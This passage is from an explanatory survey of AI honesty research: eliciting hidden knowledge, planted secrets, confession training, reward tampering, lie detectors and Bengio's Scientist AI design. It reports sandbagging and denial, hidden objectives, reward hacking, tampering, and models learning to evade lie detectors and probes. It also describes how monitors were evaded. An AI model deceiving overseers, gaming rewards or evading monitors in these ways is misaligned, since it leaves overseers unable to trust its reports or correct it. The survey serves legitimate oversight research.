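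The written reviews are more convincing than the percentages because they contain details that ordinary Llama had no access to. The persona often named the specific preference behind an answer, such as a reward model's supposed preference for country populations in brackets, and often mentioned the Oxford study. When asked about itself with no prior conversation, it often listed several of the planted errors.

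But the persona could have used what it knew in two ways. It might have detected the motive in the internal states that produced the answer, or it might have read the finished answer like any other text and recognised a preference it remembered from the documents. The last two rows of the table give some support to the second explanation. The persona did better when the adapter was on for the whole text than when it was on only for the review, even though only the review setting gives it the exact states that the main model produced. With the adapter on throughout, the model has to process the conversation again, which changes the states slightly. Dietz and colleagues offer another explanation for the difference, that an adapter active throughout can learn to amplify signs of misbehaviour as it reads. Recognition from memory would still be useful in an audit, but it wouldn't help detect a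 diamond theft that no document describes.

Another control tried to measure how much the persona relies on its own earlier reasoning. The researchers trained Gemma 3 12B to review its own answers, then swapped the two sets of instructions so that they no longer matched the answers. Accuracy fell by 9.2 percentage points. It fell by 4.5 points when they repeated the swap with a Gemma model trained to review another model's answers, which had no earlier reasoning to draw on. They attribute the 4.5 points to surface cues and the remaining 4.7 to self-knowledge. The subtraction assumes that surface cues matter equally in both sets of answers, and the researchers call it approximate. They didn't run this control on the model that produced the 96%.

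The persona generalised well to most kinds of fault missing from its training. With Qwen3-14B, it was right 90.6% of the time on held-out topics, compared with 81.0% for a linear probe. The exception was invented statistics, which it detected very poorly unless it had trained on them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may make up a figure without representing it as false, and so would have no hidden knowledge to report.

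### Suites of models with secrets

A method may work on one planted secret only because of how researchers planted it, so later work has used many secrets. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) built three families of models. The first hides a word and the second hides an encoded instruction, the same kinds of secret used in the tests of activation decoders. Models in the third family give advice suited to a user of one particular sex but deny knowing the user's sex.

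The researchers tested each model on tasks that required its secret and confirmed that the model had learned it. These models did about as well as the original models did with the secret in the prompt. A smaller language model then tried to guess each secret, with help from one elicitation method at a time.

Prefilled replies such as "My secret is:" worked best overall. Reading the models' internal states also helped consistently, but less. Those states certainly contain the secret in some cases. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), an earlier study of secret-word models, applied the model's final decoding step to its middle layers to find out which words they made most likely. While one model was giving hints about "smile", the probability of that word peaked around layers 30 to 37, although the model never wrote it.

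*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) has the largest suite, with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B covering 14 hidden behaviours such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country and opposition to AI regulation. The researchers planted each behaviour in some models with documents describing it and in others with conversations demonstrating it. They then trained the models not to confess, some only with examples of good concealment and others with a penalty for confessing as well. An investigating agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and submitted ten guesses, and an investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

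| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, or other unusual ways of sampling from the model | 34.5–35.0% |
| A second model that writes many openings for plain text | 58.0% |
| A second model that writes many prefilled replies | 51.6% |
| Injection of a vector meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

Prefilling alone did not help this agent, though it was the best method in the suite by Cywiński and colleagues, probably because their guesser started with information about the kind of secret to look for. An agent without that information, which might be looking for a loyalty or a habit of inventing citations, needs to try many openings, and the second model supplied them.

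Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a method could produce good evidence without helping the agent. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool, and sometimes it couldn't pick out the useful results or turn them into a correct guess. The suite therefore measures the agent as well as the method, and the methods might rank differently with a better agent.

### Whether planted knowledge resembles natural knowledge

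Overseers care about planted secrets only as stand-ins for knowledge that a model acquires without anyone intending it. Planted secrets are probably easier to find. Marks and colleagues spelled out their model's motives in its training documents, whereas a goal that emerges from ordinary training may never be written down. They also added the documents in a separate phase after the model's normal training, which made the planted facts easy to elicit. Given no prompt at all, the model produced information about reward-model errors in 12 of 500 samples. A naturally acquired secret seems unlikely to appear that often in unprompted text.

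AuditBench provides the most direct evidence, because it holds the behaviour constant and varies how it is planted. With the best tool, the agent succeeded on 86.6% of attempts against models that were trained on documents and had learned concealment only from good examples. The tool helped modestly on models trained on demonstrations, and its benefit largely disappeared when training had also penalised confessions. Several methods that read or change internal states, including activation decoders, on average raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easier document-trained models, but made almost no difference on those trained on demonstrations.

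Fine-tuning may leave traces that reveal the secret. Sheshadri and colleagues cite earlier work by Minder and others that used simple techniques to recover the subject of some models' fine-tuning documents from their activations. Cywiński and colleagues mixed the examples for two of their families with ten times as much unrelated chat so that such traces wouldn't make methods for reading activations look unrealistically good. How much of the model fine-tuning changes can also matter. When Mallen and colleagues updated all of a model's weights instead of training a small adapter, the share of the gap recovered by their best probe fell from 76% to 69%.

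However, researchers usually train models to hide the planted knowledge, whereas a model may not have been trained to hide what it learned naturally. A model that has never had a reason to mention something might disclose it when asked. Marks and colleagues accept that their concealment training may be unrealistic for this reason. It could also be too weak, since they cut it short for technical reasons and expect future models to keep secrets better.

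Some planted secrets are also less artificial than the Oxford study. Cywiński and colleagues left the secret word and the user's sex out of their training data, so the models had to infer them from examples, as they might infer a fact about their users in ordinary training. The knowledge tested in the quirky models is less artificial still, because researchers mainly planted Bob's mistakes, and the models had presumably learned much of their geography and arithmetic in pretraining. The probes' success is therefore some evidence that natural knowledge stays readable when a model has learned to output something else, at least for simple facts in small models.

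The honest persona also learned from faults that instructions had brought out in ordinary models, and then recognised planted ones. This shows that the two kinds of fault have something in common, but overseers need transfer in the other direction, from secrets they planted to secrets they didn't. Dietz and colleagues came closest to testing this when they manually checked a model with a political bias. The persona reliably acknowledged the bias, but it was already well known, which made the test easy.

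Overseers could find harder tests in incidents where they learned the truth by other means. Cywiński and colleagues mention that OpenAI's o3 deliberately underperformed on a fictional safety evaluation and then denied it, and that other models have used leaked test cases to solve programming problems without disclosing it. Nobody planted these secrets, but the records contain the answers, so researchers could check whether the methods that do best on planted secrets also do best on unplanted ones. The rankings already change with the method of planting, so they may change here too.

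## Planting mistakes and rewarding their admission

Overseers can also plant a mistake in the model's earlier answer. Because they wrote the mistake, they can ask the model about it and check whether the reply is accurate. Other designs leave the answer alone and change how the rewards link it to the report, so that the model loses no reward by admitting a fault.

### Training a model to err and then admit it

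In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) call their version self-report fine-tuning. They used 385 school-level questions from 12 subjects. Each question appears in two training examples, 770 in total, and the assistant answers correctly in one and incorrectly in the other. The user then asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant always replies honestly. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on both of the assistant's turns, so the model learned to make the mistakes as well as to admit them.

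None of these examples involves a hidden objective, so the researchers tested whether the habit of admission would carry over to one. They gave the model four tasks lasting 20 to 150 turns. In the system prompt, they added a second objective and told the model to keep it secret. While organising a day trip, for example, the model had to keep sending the user's location to an outside email address. Afterwards, an interrogator asked whether it had hidden goals.

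The original GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden objective. The fine-tuned model almost always admitted to one when it had one, and claimed one in at most 1% of the control cases, where it had none. Detection scored 0.98 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. The researchers also divided each objective into three details and counted a detail as recovered if it came up in at least half of ten interrogations. They recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, and none from the original model. In a harder version, they gave the model an innocent objective to offer as a cover story, which made no difference on three of the four tasks.

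The training didn't make the model behave better. It completed its hidden objectives and evaded a monitor about as often as before.

Two variations help explain the result. In the first, the researchers trained the model only on the admissions and supplied the mistakes ready-made. The resulting model revealed no details of its objective on any task. The second added an instruction to answer falsely, which made the mistakes more like the model's own and partly restored the effect.

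The other variation used expert-level questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong in all ten attempts, usually with the same wrong answer. Most of the carry-over disappeared when the training reports matched the truth, but much of it came back when they matched what the model apparently believed, even though those reports were false. This fits the distinction between honest answers and true ones, because training a model to call an answer false when it believes the answer is true trains it to lie, even if the answer is in fact false. Overseers therefore need questions to which they know the answer and know that the model does too. School questions meet this condition, unlike questions about latent variables.

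The experiment also provides little evidence about facts that only the model can see, because the secret was written in the system prompt and anyone with the full transcript could have reported it. Li and colleagues gave the fine-tuned model transcripts produced by the original GPT-4.1, and it detected the hidden objectives in them nearly as well as its own, but it recovered fewer details and was misled more by cover stories. Most of the improvement in detection therefore seems to come from a greater tendency to disclose what the text already contains.

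Some of that willingness may be disobedience. Revealing the secret meant breaking a system instruction, and the fine-tuned model followed system instructions over conflicting user requests 61% of the time, down from 72%. The researchers doubt that this was the main cause. They also warn that the results may not apply to objectives learned in training, as in the hidden-objective audit, because a model may be unable to put such an objective into words.

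### A confession with its own reward

Self-report fine-tuning requires mistakes that the overseers already know about. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that doesn't. After the model answers, a system message asks it for a report, called a confession. The confession lists the instructions and constraints that the answer should have satisfied, says whether it satisfied each one, and mentions any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model grades the confession on whether the list is complete, the analysis is accurate and the uncertainties are covered. This grade affects only the reward for the confession, not the reward for the answer.

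Rewarding the program and the report separately is meant to remove the model's motive to conceal cheating. Suppose the model earns 1 for a program that cheats on its tests if nobody notices, and 0 if somebody does. If a single grader reads both the program and the report, admitting to the cheating reduces the model's reward from 1 to 0. With separate rewards, the model keeps the 1 and can earn more by admitting that it cheated.

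OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, there was a 4.4% chance that the model would break its instructions and then fail to confess. As OpenAI words it, that is a share of all cases, so the confession rate depends on how often the model misbehaved. It would have confessed to about 91% of its misbehaviour if it misbehaved in half of the cases, but only 56% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them. According to OpenAI, almost all the failures to confess came from genuine confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or a mistake the model hadn't noticed.

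In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge that was bad at counting. One prompt asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge became worse at spotting failures as training went on. The same judge graded the model's confessions, but they became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

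Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain how a judge that is easy to fool can still reward honesty. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem properly and a 50% chance of fooling the judge with a cheat, so cheating has the higher expected reward. A false denial in the confession may also have a 50% chance of fooling the judge, but a true admission is easy to support because the model can point to the cheat. If the judge accepts a true admission with probability p and a false denial with probability q, and both earn the same reward when accepted, admission has the higher expected reward whenever p is greater than q.

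Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after a newer training run. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well. When it had misbehaved, the trained model was more likely to say outright that its answer had failed an objective because of the misbehavior. The exception was a test for sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, in which the model was told that a score above 50% would prevent its deployment. In most of the apparent failures to confess, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but did not explicitly say it had done so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues call these cases borderline. But a judge can confirm wrong answers much more easily than a motive, so this is one place where a model might admit only what a grader could find.

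### Separating an action from its marks

Kumar, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind (2020) tried another way of breaking the connection between what a system does and the reward it gets. In *REALab*, they built a simulated world that has no protected channel for rewards. The world stores each reward as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push to change the reward.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a training method for agents that can tamper with their supervisor's feedback. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, asks the supervisor to evaluate the other, and learns only from that evaluation.

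Suppose the agent can guard a diamond, which the supervisor rates 1, or push the blocks, which the supervisor rates 0 but which adds 10 to whatever rating the blocks record. In ordinary training, pushing the blocks earns 10 and guarding earns 1. With decoupled approval, an agent that pushes the blocks 20% of the time adds an average of 2 to every rating. Asking about guarding then earns an average of 3 and asking about pushing earns 2, and this difference of 1 stays the same however often the agent tampers.

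The proof assumes that tampering raises all ratings equally. If pushing the blocks added 10 only to ratings of that action, asking about it would earn an average of 2 while asking about guarding earned 1, and training would favour tampering. Training would still favour guarding if the agent pushed the blocks less than 10% of the time. Uesato and colleagues similarly suggest that some guarantee may still hold if such actions are rare enough at each step.

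They tested the method on agents that collected apples:

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards, stored in the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action carried out | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of an independently drawn action | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

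Most of the improvement came from using approval, even without decoupling. The agent optimised approval one step at a time, so it had no reason to look for chances to tamper later. Decoupling then reduced tampering from 18% to 6%, the same rate as for an agent with nothing to gain from tampering. With a different learning algorithm, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%.

Confessions have only part of this protection. A confession can't change the reward for the answer, but the judge must read the confession to grade it, so a persuasive falsehood can still raise the confession's grade. The model also uses the same weights for the answer and the confession, so training one may change the other. When Li and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 only to give false answers, with no admissions, its accuracy in reporting on those answers fell from 99% to 72% (guessing gives 50%).

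Neither method gives the supervisor knowledge it lacks. The simulated supervisor in the apple experiments got its opinions from a network trained on the true rewards. A supervisor that couldn't tell whether a plan involved tampering might approve the plan, whether or not the agent was about to carry it out.

### When the judge cannot follow the admission

The argument for confessions fails when a false denial is more believable than a true admission. Suppose the vault's AI has switched on the camera override to hide an empty pedestal, and the judge can see only the camera feed. The AI could confess and cite the weight sensor, but the judge can't read that sensor and may mark the confession inaccurate. If the judge accepts 90% of such confessions and 99% of denials, the AI does better by denying. It then acts as an evaluation simulator, as the theorem on mistaken evaluators predicts.

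A model could also admit some minor faults and leave out the serious one. If the judge doesn't notice the omission, the confession will look complete. Barak and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in the fixed format of the reports, since a model may answer only the questions people knew to ask.

Overseers could give a larger reward for admitting a serious fault. With the figures above, an accepted admission would have to earn over 10% more than an accepted denial. But this could encourage false confessions. If the reward is 20% larger and the judge accepts an innocent model's denial 99% of the time, the model would earn more on average by inventing a serious fault whenever the judge would believe it more than 82.5% of the time.

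A model may also be more likely to admit its faults if it can't predict which ones the judge will find, because omitting one is then risky. Overseers can increase that risk by giving the judge more time to investigate. They can also stage opportunities to cheat and grade the model's confessions against their own record, which has the same benefits and limits as staging the camera override.

Even a willing model may not know enough about itself to give a useful report. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' behaviour with what they said about themselves when given only an abstract description of a situation. The average correlation was 0.04 for direct questions, and the models understated their harmful behaviour. Confessions have an advantage because the model can reread what it has just done. It may also have access to the internal states that produced the answer, but Barak and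 colleagues had not yet tested whether models confess more accurately to their own actions than to another model's.

### Putting a lie detector in the loop

If a judge can't find a lie by reading the answer, overseers can give it a detector that reads the model's activations. But training may teach the model to avoid the detector. This happened with the tampering detector in the second row of the table above. The detector caught all tampering by an ordinary agent that the researchers had kept out of the detector's training. But the agent trained against the detector learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

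To study this problem in language models, Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, created about 65,000 examples, each with a truthful and a deceptive response. In one, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful response describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies it. The system prompt describes the incident, so it is clear which response is a lie.

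The researchers trained a linear detector on 5% of the examples, using correct labels, and used it to label the rest. A truthful response received a value of 1, a lie that the detector caught received −1, and a lie that it missed received 2. These values imitate reviewers who prefer a pleasant lie unless an alarm prompts them to check more carefully. The researchers then trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B in two ways. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to each prompt and learns from their scores. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns from fixed pairs of responses rather than writing its own.

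| Training method | Lies the detector caught during labelling | Lies in the trained model's responses |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the share of deceptive responses jumped above 85% once the detector caught fewer than about 70% to 75% of lies. If every lie had the same chance t of being caught, lying would earn an average reward of 2(1 − t) − t, which exceeds the reward of 1 for telling the truth only when t is below one third. The models lied at detection rates well above one third, so they must have learned which kinds of lie the detector missed.

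DPO kept the rate of lying below 25% at realistic detection rates. Cundy and Gleave think this is because a model that sees only one pair of responses per prompt has trouble working out what fools the detector. The model still has an incentive to lie, so its honesty depends on not learning how to fool the detector.

Penalizing the model for moving too far from an earlier version of itself also helped. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty under GRPO reduced deception almost to zero. With a weak penalty, around 90% of responses were undetected lies, and at the weakest setting those lies all followed one formula that began with a remark about responding cautiously. The penalty mattered much less when the detector caught about 90% of lies. Developers may find it hard to keep the penalty strong in practice, because they have been using weaker and weaker ones for reasoning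 models.

The detector always read the original model's activations, so the trained models must have evaded it through their choice of words, not by disguising their internal states. Many of the evasive lies still scored well above the truthful responses, so a stricter threshold would have caught them, though with more false alarms. Detection is usually more accurate on larger models, but these models may also need fewer examples to learn what a detector misses. Cundy and Gleave therefore recommend keeping a separate monitor out of the training.

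The detector's design also matters. Theirs was a linear probe that read the activations at the end of the response. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that such probes, and probes that average over the whole response, were easy to evade as responses grew longer during training. A probe that learns which parts of the response to focus on was less sensitive to length.

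*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites another study's finding that a probe fitted before training stays largely reliable even if its score affects the reward, as long as no gradient passes through it. With a gradient, the training algorithm can compute how to change the model's weights to lower the probe's score. Without one, the model has to find evasions by trial and error. Blocking the gradient isn't a sufficient safeguard, because models learned to evade Cundy and Gleave's detector even though it passed them no gradient.

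A detector can also reward admissions directly. *Features as Rewards* (2026) used probes on the original model's activations to reward a model for retracting or correcting statements it had made up. The full reward also required the text to be readable and relevant. The model learned to correct claims when it knew the right answer and to withdraw them when it didn't. Made-up statements fell by 58%, though some of that drop may come from generating 32 candidates and selecting the best. A judge that reads only the text would have to know the facts to grade these retractions, whereas the probe can draw on what the original model knew. Training the probe still requires examples with known answers.

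## Marking which training statements are facts and which are claims

Language models learn from text in which true statements, honest mistakes and lies all look alike. LawZero, a Montréal nonprofit whose scientific director is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, proposes a design called Scientist AI, which labels every statement in the text before training as either a fact or something that somebody claimed. The overseers do not alter the situation the system reports on, and nobody rewards the system for answers that please a judge.

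*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the design. Its main component, the Predictor, takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the input is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the output is 0.05. An ordinary language model's probabilities instead describe which words are likely to come next. The paper supports the design with proofs and informal arguments but reports no experiments.

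### Two kinds of record

A factual record contains a direct measurement, the output of a program or a proven statement. Almost everything else becomes a "communication act", a record of what a particular source said, where and when. For example, the Flat Earth Society's website stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The record of that statement is true even though the claim is false, because the website did say it.

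A user can then ask about the diamond in two ways. One is to ask how likely someone is to say that the diamond is safe, which the Predictor should answer much as a language model would. The other is to ask how likely the diamond is to be safe. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) said that this factual form gives access to what the AI "really thinks". If a false camera picture hides a theft, an honest reporter answers the factual question with "gone", while an evaluation simulator answers "present" because it treats both forms as questions about what people would conclude.

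### Truth as a hidden cause

Outside mathematics and formal science, most of the data are claims, so the Predictor would get little training on the factual form. Bengio and colleagues therefore add a second trained component, the Explainer, which generates hidden statements that might account for a record. If the record is "the guard said the diamond was gone", the Explainer must generate "the diamond was gone" and can also generate other causes, such as a motive for lying. The Predictor assigns each generated statement a probability, and the training error depends on how well these statements account for the record. This trains the Predictor to estimate whether the diamond was gone even if nobody ever checked.

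The design is meant to favour explaining claims over imitating them, because a single fact can account for many claims. Suppose 20 people report on the diamond. A model that treated their reports only as things people say would have to learn how the reports relate to each other across all 190 pairs of people. A model with a hidden variable for the diamond needs only 20 links, one for each person's reliability. The same variable helps to predict what the scale shows and whether the owner calls the police.

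Bengio and colleagues assume that such factual variables will usually be central to the best explanations, since people's beliefs generally come from the state of the world. That is plausible, but a variable for "what everyone believes about the diamond" would also need just 20 links. It would be a worse explanation than the factual variable only if the data included things that depend on the diamond itself.

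### Two sources and a spokesman

Bengio and colleagues don't work through a case of conflicting reports, so the following figures are invented. Before either report, the probability that the diamond was gone on a certain night is 50%. The guard's log is right 90% of the time and a visitor is right 60% of the time, whether or not the diamond is there, and their errors are independent. The guard recorded the diamond as gone, but the visitor reports that it was present.

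If the diamond was gone, the probability of this pair of reports is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. If it was present, the probability is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. The probability that the diamond was gone is therefore

0.36 / (0.36 + 0.06) ≈ 86%.

The Predictor can also estimate what a third person would say. The museum's spokesman always says "safe" when the diamond is there, and he says it 80% of the time when the diamond is gone. If there is a 14% chance that the diamond is there, the probability that he says "safe" is 0.14 × 1 + 0.86 × 0.8, or about 83%.

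| Reports so far | Probability that the diamond was gone | Probability that the spokesman says "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 90% |
| Log says "gone" | 90% | 82% |
| Log says "gone", visitor says "present" | 86% | 83% |
| Both say "gone" | 93% | 81% |

The two columns are consistent. A system that imitated the spokesman would nearly always say "safe", and would be predicting him correctly. The reports have little effect on what he says, though they greatly change the probability of a theft. The Predictor would have to learn from its data how reliable each source is, for instance from nights when a measurement showed whether a claim was true. The details attached to each claim help because they identify who made it.

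### What the honesty guarantee requires

In the vault example, an honest answer was the one the AI itself considered most probable. Bengio and colleagues instead call the Predictor honest if it approximates the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from a starting set of assumptions (the prior) and the labelled data. This posterior can be wrong if the data are poor, but it doesn't depend on what anybody wants to hear.

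Their argument for honesty has five steps:

1. The training error is zero only if the Predictor gives the posterior probability for every query in a large family.
2. With enough computation, the Predictor approaches the posterior on the queries it will receive. More exactly, the share of queries on which the two differ by more than δ shrinks towards zero, and δ does too.
3. Choose a small number ρ. The Predictor is overconfident if it gives a probability above 1 − ρ/2 when the posterior is below 1 − ρ, or makes the equivalent mistake near zero. Either mistake requires a gap of more than ρ/2, so once δ is below ρ/2, overconfident answers become vanishingly rare.
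4. Many questions have no certain answer, but "the posterior probability of a theft is between 90% and 95%" is either true or false. A Predictor close to the posterior can settle such statements if it leaves a margin for its own error.
5. The Predictor interprets the words of a query as the user intends, or treats any ambiguity as uncertainty.

With ρ = 0.1, the third step rules out nearly all cases where the Predictor assigns more than 95% probability to something the posterior puts below 90%. That step follows from the second by a short proof, but the second is an assumption. The first is a requirement on the training procedure, and the fifth is an assumption supported by informal arguments. Nobody can calculate the exact posterior for a problem of this size, so training has to approach it by removing inconsistencies among the Predictor's probabilities.

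The guarantee doesn't ensure that the Predictor's answers reveal everything it has worked out in its hidden layers. Bengio and colleagues accept that such an omission wouldn't count as overconfidence. In his talk, Bengio said that the design doesn't solve ELK, because the AI might answer "unknown" when it knows the answer, but that people could trust it when it was confident. He considers this enough for safety, because overseers can refuse any action that the AI isn't confident is harmless.

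That is a sensible way to use an uncertain answer. But the guarantee covers only a share of queries, and some overconfident answers may remain at any finite stage of training. If 1% of answers were overconfident, all of them could concern hidden thefts.

A separate theorem addresses the risk that such errors add up to something dangerous. It considers Predictors with similar training error and bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous one:

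probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any such group before training, and C is the most by which training can multiply that fraction. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot harms 100 users over 100 conversational turns each, and the Predictor wrongly approves every turn. If each error had an independent probability of 1%, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They expect C to be small because training never rewards the Predictor for the consequences of its answers, a property they call consequence-invariance.

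The chatbot calculation is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent, but the intuition behind the theorem is much weaker if they have a common source. A Predictor that treated every factual question as a question about what people would conclude could make thousands of matching errors from that single misreading, even if their consequences had no influence on it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a systematic misreading could be dangerous, but argue that it should be rare and would tend to conflict with the rest of the data. The theorem also isn't meant to cover harms that a single mistake can cause, such as a theft that succeeds because of one false "present".

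### Who decides what counts as a fact

The people who design the labelling program decide which training statements are marked as facts and which as claims. Bengio and colleagues specify what the program must achieve but don't provide a finished algorithm, and their examples are looser than their rule. They offer "The Earth orbits the Sun" as a verified fact, although it isn't a single measurement, a program's output or a mathematical proof. LawZero gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement. Bengio and colleagues classify scientific theories that people communicate as claims, and they don't require the Predictor to accept the current consensus.

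Labelling a false claim as a fact is a much worse error than labelling a fact as a claim, because it makes the Predictor treat a falsehood as certain, while the reverse error only loses some information. In the example above, labelling the guard's log as fact would raise the probability of a theft from 86% to 100%, and no testimony from the visitor could lower it again. The design therefore treats a statement as a claim unless there is a strong reason not to. Bengio and colleagues also suggest checking the data for suspicious records and having the system withhold answers when it is uncertain.

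After Bengio's talk, an audience member pointed out that an adversary who knew about the labelling could manipulate it. Bengio replied that the factual label would be reserved for data known to be true, and that developers would have to secure the labelling process. A false claim planted on a website would then enter the data only as a claim that appeared on that website. The paper acknowledges that the labelling program itself could still be attacked. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, argues more broadly that the plan does not adequately address the consequences of success.

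Even a measurement can be mislabeled. When the vault's camera shows a diamond, "the camera showed a diamond" is a fact, but "the diamond was there" is an inference, which is false whenever the override hides a theft. A program that recorded the inference as a fact would add the evaluator's mistake to the training data.

### When every source makes the same mistake

In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues consider an internet flooded with the statement that the Earth is flat. A language model trained on that text would tend to repeat the statement. They argue that if the training data were labelled to separate facts from claims, each repetition would mainly teach the system about the people who make the claim.

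This works if the Predictor knows that the claims aren't independent. Suppose someone watching the small vault's camera reports that the diamond is present, and the report is 91% likely to be right. If two more viewers agree, the probability is still 91%, because all three saw the same picture. A Predictor that treated the reports as independent would put it at 99.9%. The Predictor could work out that they aren't independent if the records mentioned the camera, or if it had seen viewers make the same mistakes in cases that a measurement later settled.

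Labelling statements as claims can stop the Predictor from treating repetition as proof, but it can't supply evidence that nobody recorded. If the sources share a mistake that no measurement contradicts, the posterior may be confidently wrong, and even a perfectly trained Predictor would then be wrong too. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether the data contain enough information to recognise a given danger, and they exclude harms from honest mistakes caused by a lack of data.

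### Whether a factual question gets a factual answer

The design's hardest case is when the evidence exists but the Predictor has attached the wrong meaning to the question. Suppose the overseers inspect the diamond on 1,000 nights and correctly record the results as facts. "The diamond is present" could then mean that the diamond is there, or that an inspector would record it as there. The two meanings give different answers only if a thief later leaves a fake that would fool any inspector. The impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues is based on this ambiguity. One of those colleagues, Francis Rhys Ward, also co-wrote the Scientist AI paper.

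Bengio and colleagues reply that a statement gets its meaning from everything it helps to explain. The same words appear in claims by different people, in translations and in contradictions, and their meaning has to fit the measurements too. A statement about the diamond helps explain a thief's offer to sell it if the statement describes where the diamond is, but not if it describes only an inspector's opinion. A variable with the wrong meaning would need extra exceptions for such records, and the prior favours simpler explanations. If there is too little evidence to settle the meaning, they say, the Predictor should be uncertain or give no answer.

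This argument works well for diamonds, which leave traces that people write about. It is weaker for the facts that matter most to ELK, because people may have recorded few consequences of something they can't observe or understand. A Predictor also won't automatically express the recommended uncertainty. If it had settled on the inspector's opinion, it would answer "present" with full confidence.

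Bengio and colleagues say that the design only partly mitigates the ELK problem. Beliefs that the system can't put into words might never reach the Explainer. In his talk, Bengio said he couldn't completely rule out that the meanings of hidden variables would drift, and suggested testing whether they match the meanings in an ordinary language model. This test would detect a Predictor that used words strangely, but it might miss the inspector problem, because an ordinary model could have learned the same confusion from human text.

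A question can also be phrased as factual and still ask for imitation. Fornasiere and colleagues give the example of asking what, "factually", an expert chemist would do to make LSD, and they propose filtering out questions about how agents behave. In the vault example, "What would an expert inspector conclude?" is such a question, and a correct answer to it could still conceal the theft.

### Tests that could settle the matter

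LawZero's announcement of the paper, titled *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), calls the paper a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues described the work as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scales. Bengio and colleagues propose asking about the same claim in both forms, rewording and translating questions, and checking whether the answers contradict each other. They also want to test the factual form on subjects where the training data contain almost only claims.

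A consistent evaluation simulator could pass several of these tests. It could give the same mistaken answer in French and English and distinguish the spokesman's words from an inspector's conclusion. Researchers can catch it only by asking questions to which they know the answer but on which the best human judgement is wrong.

Researchers could create such questions by inventing a museum and writing reports from its guards, visitors and inspectors, along with traces of some thefts, such as scale readings and sales records. They would then ask the model, in factual form, about thefts that nobody inspected and that would have fooled an inspector. Bengio and colleagues intend to train the real Predictor from scratch, but they say that fine-tuning an existing language model on labelled data could already provide evidence. A second model trained on the same records with shuffled labels would show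 how much the labels contribute. If only the model with correct labels answered "gone", as the scale readings and sales records indicate, that would be direct evidence for the design.
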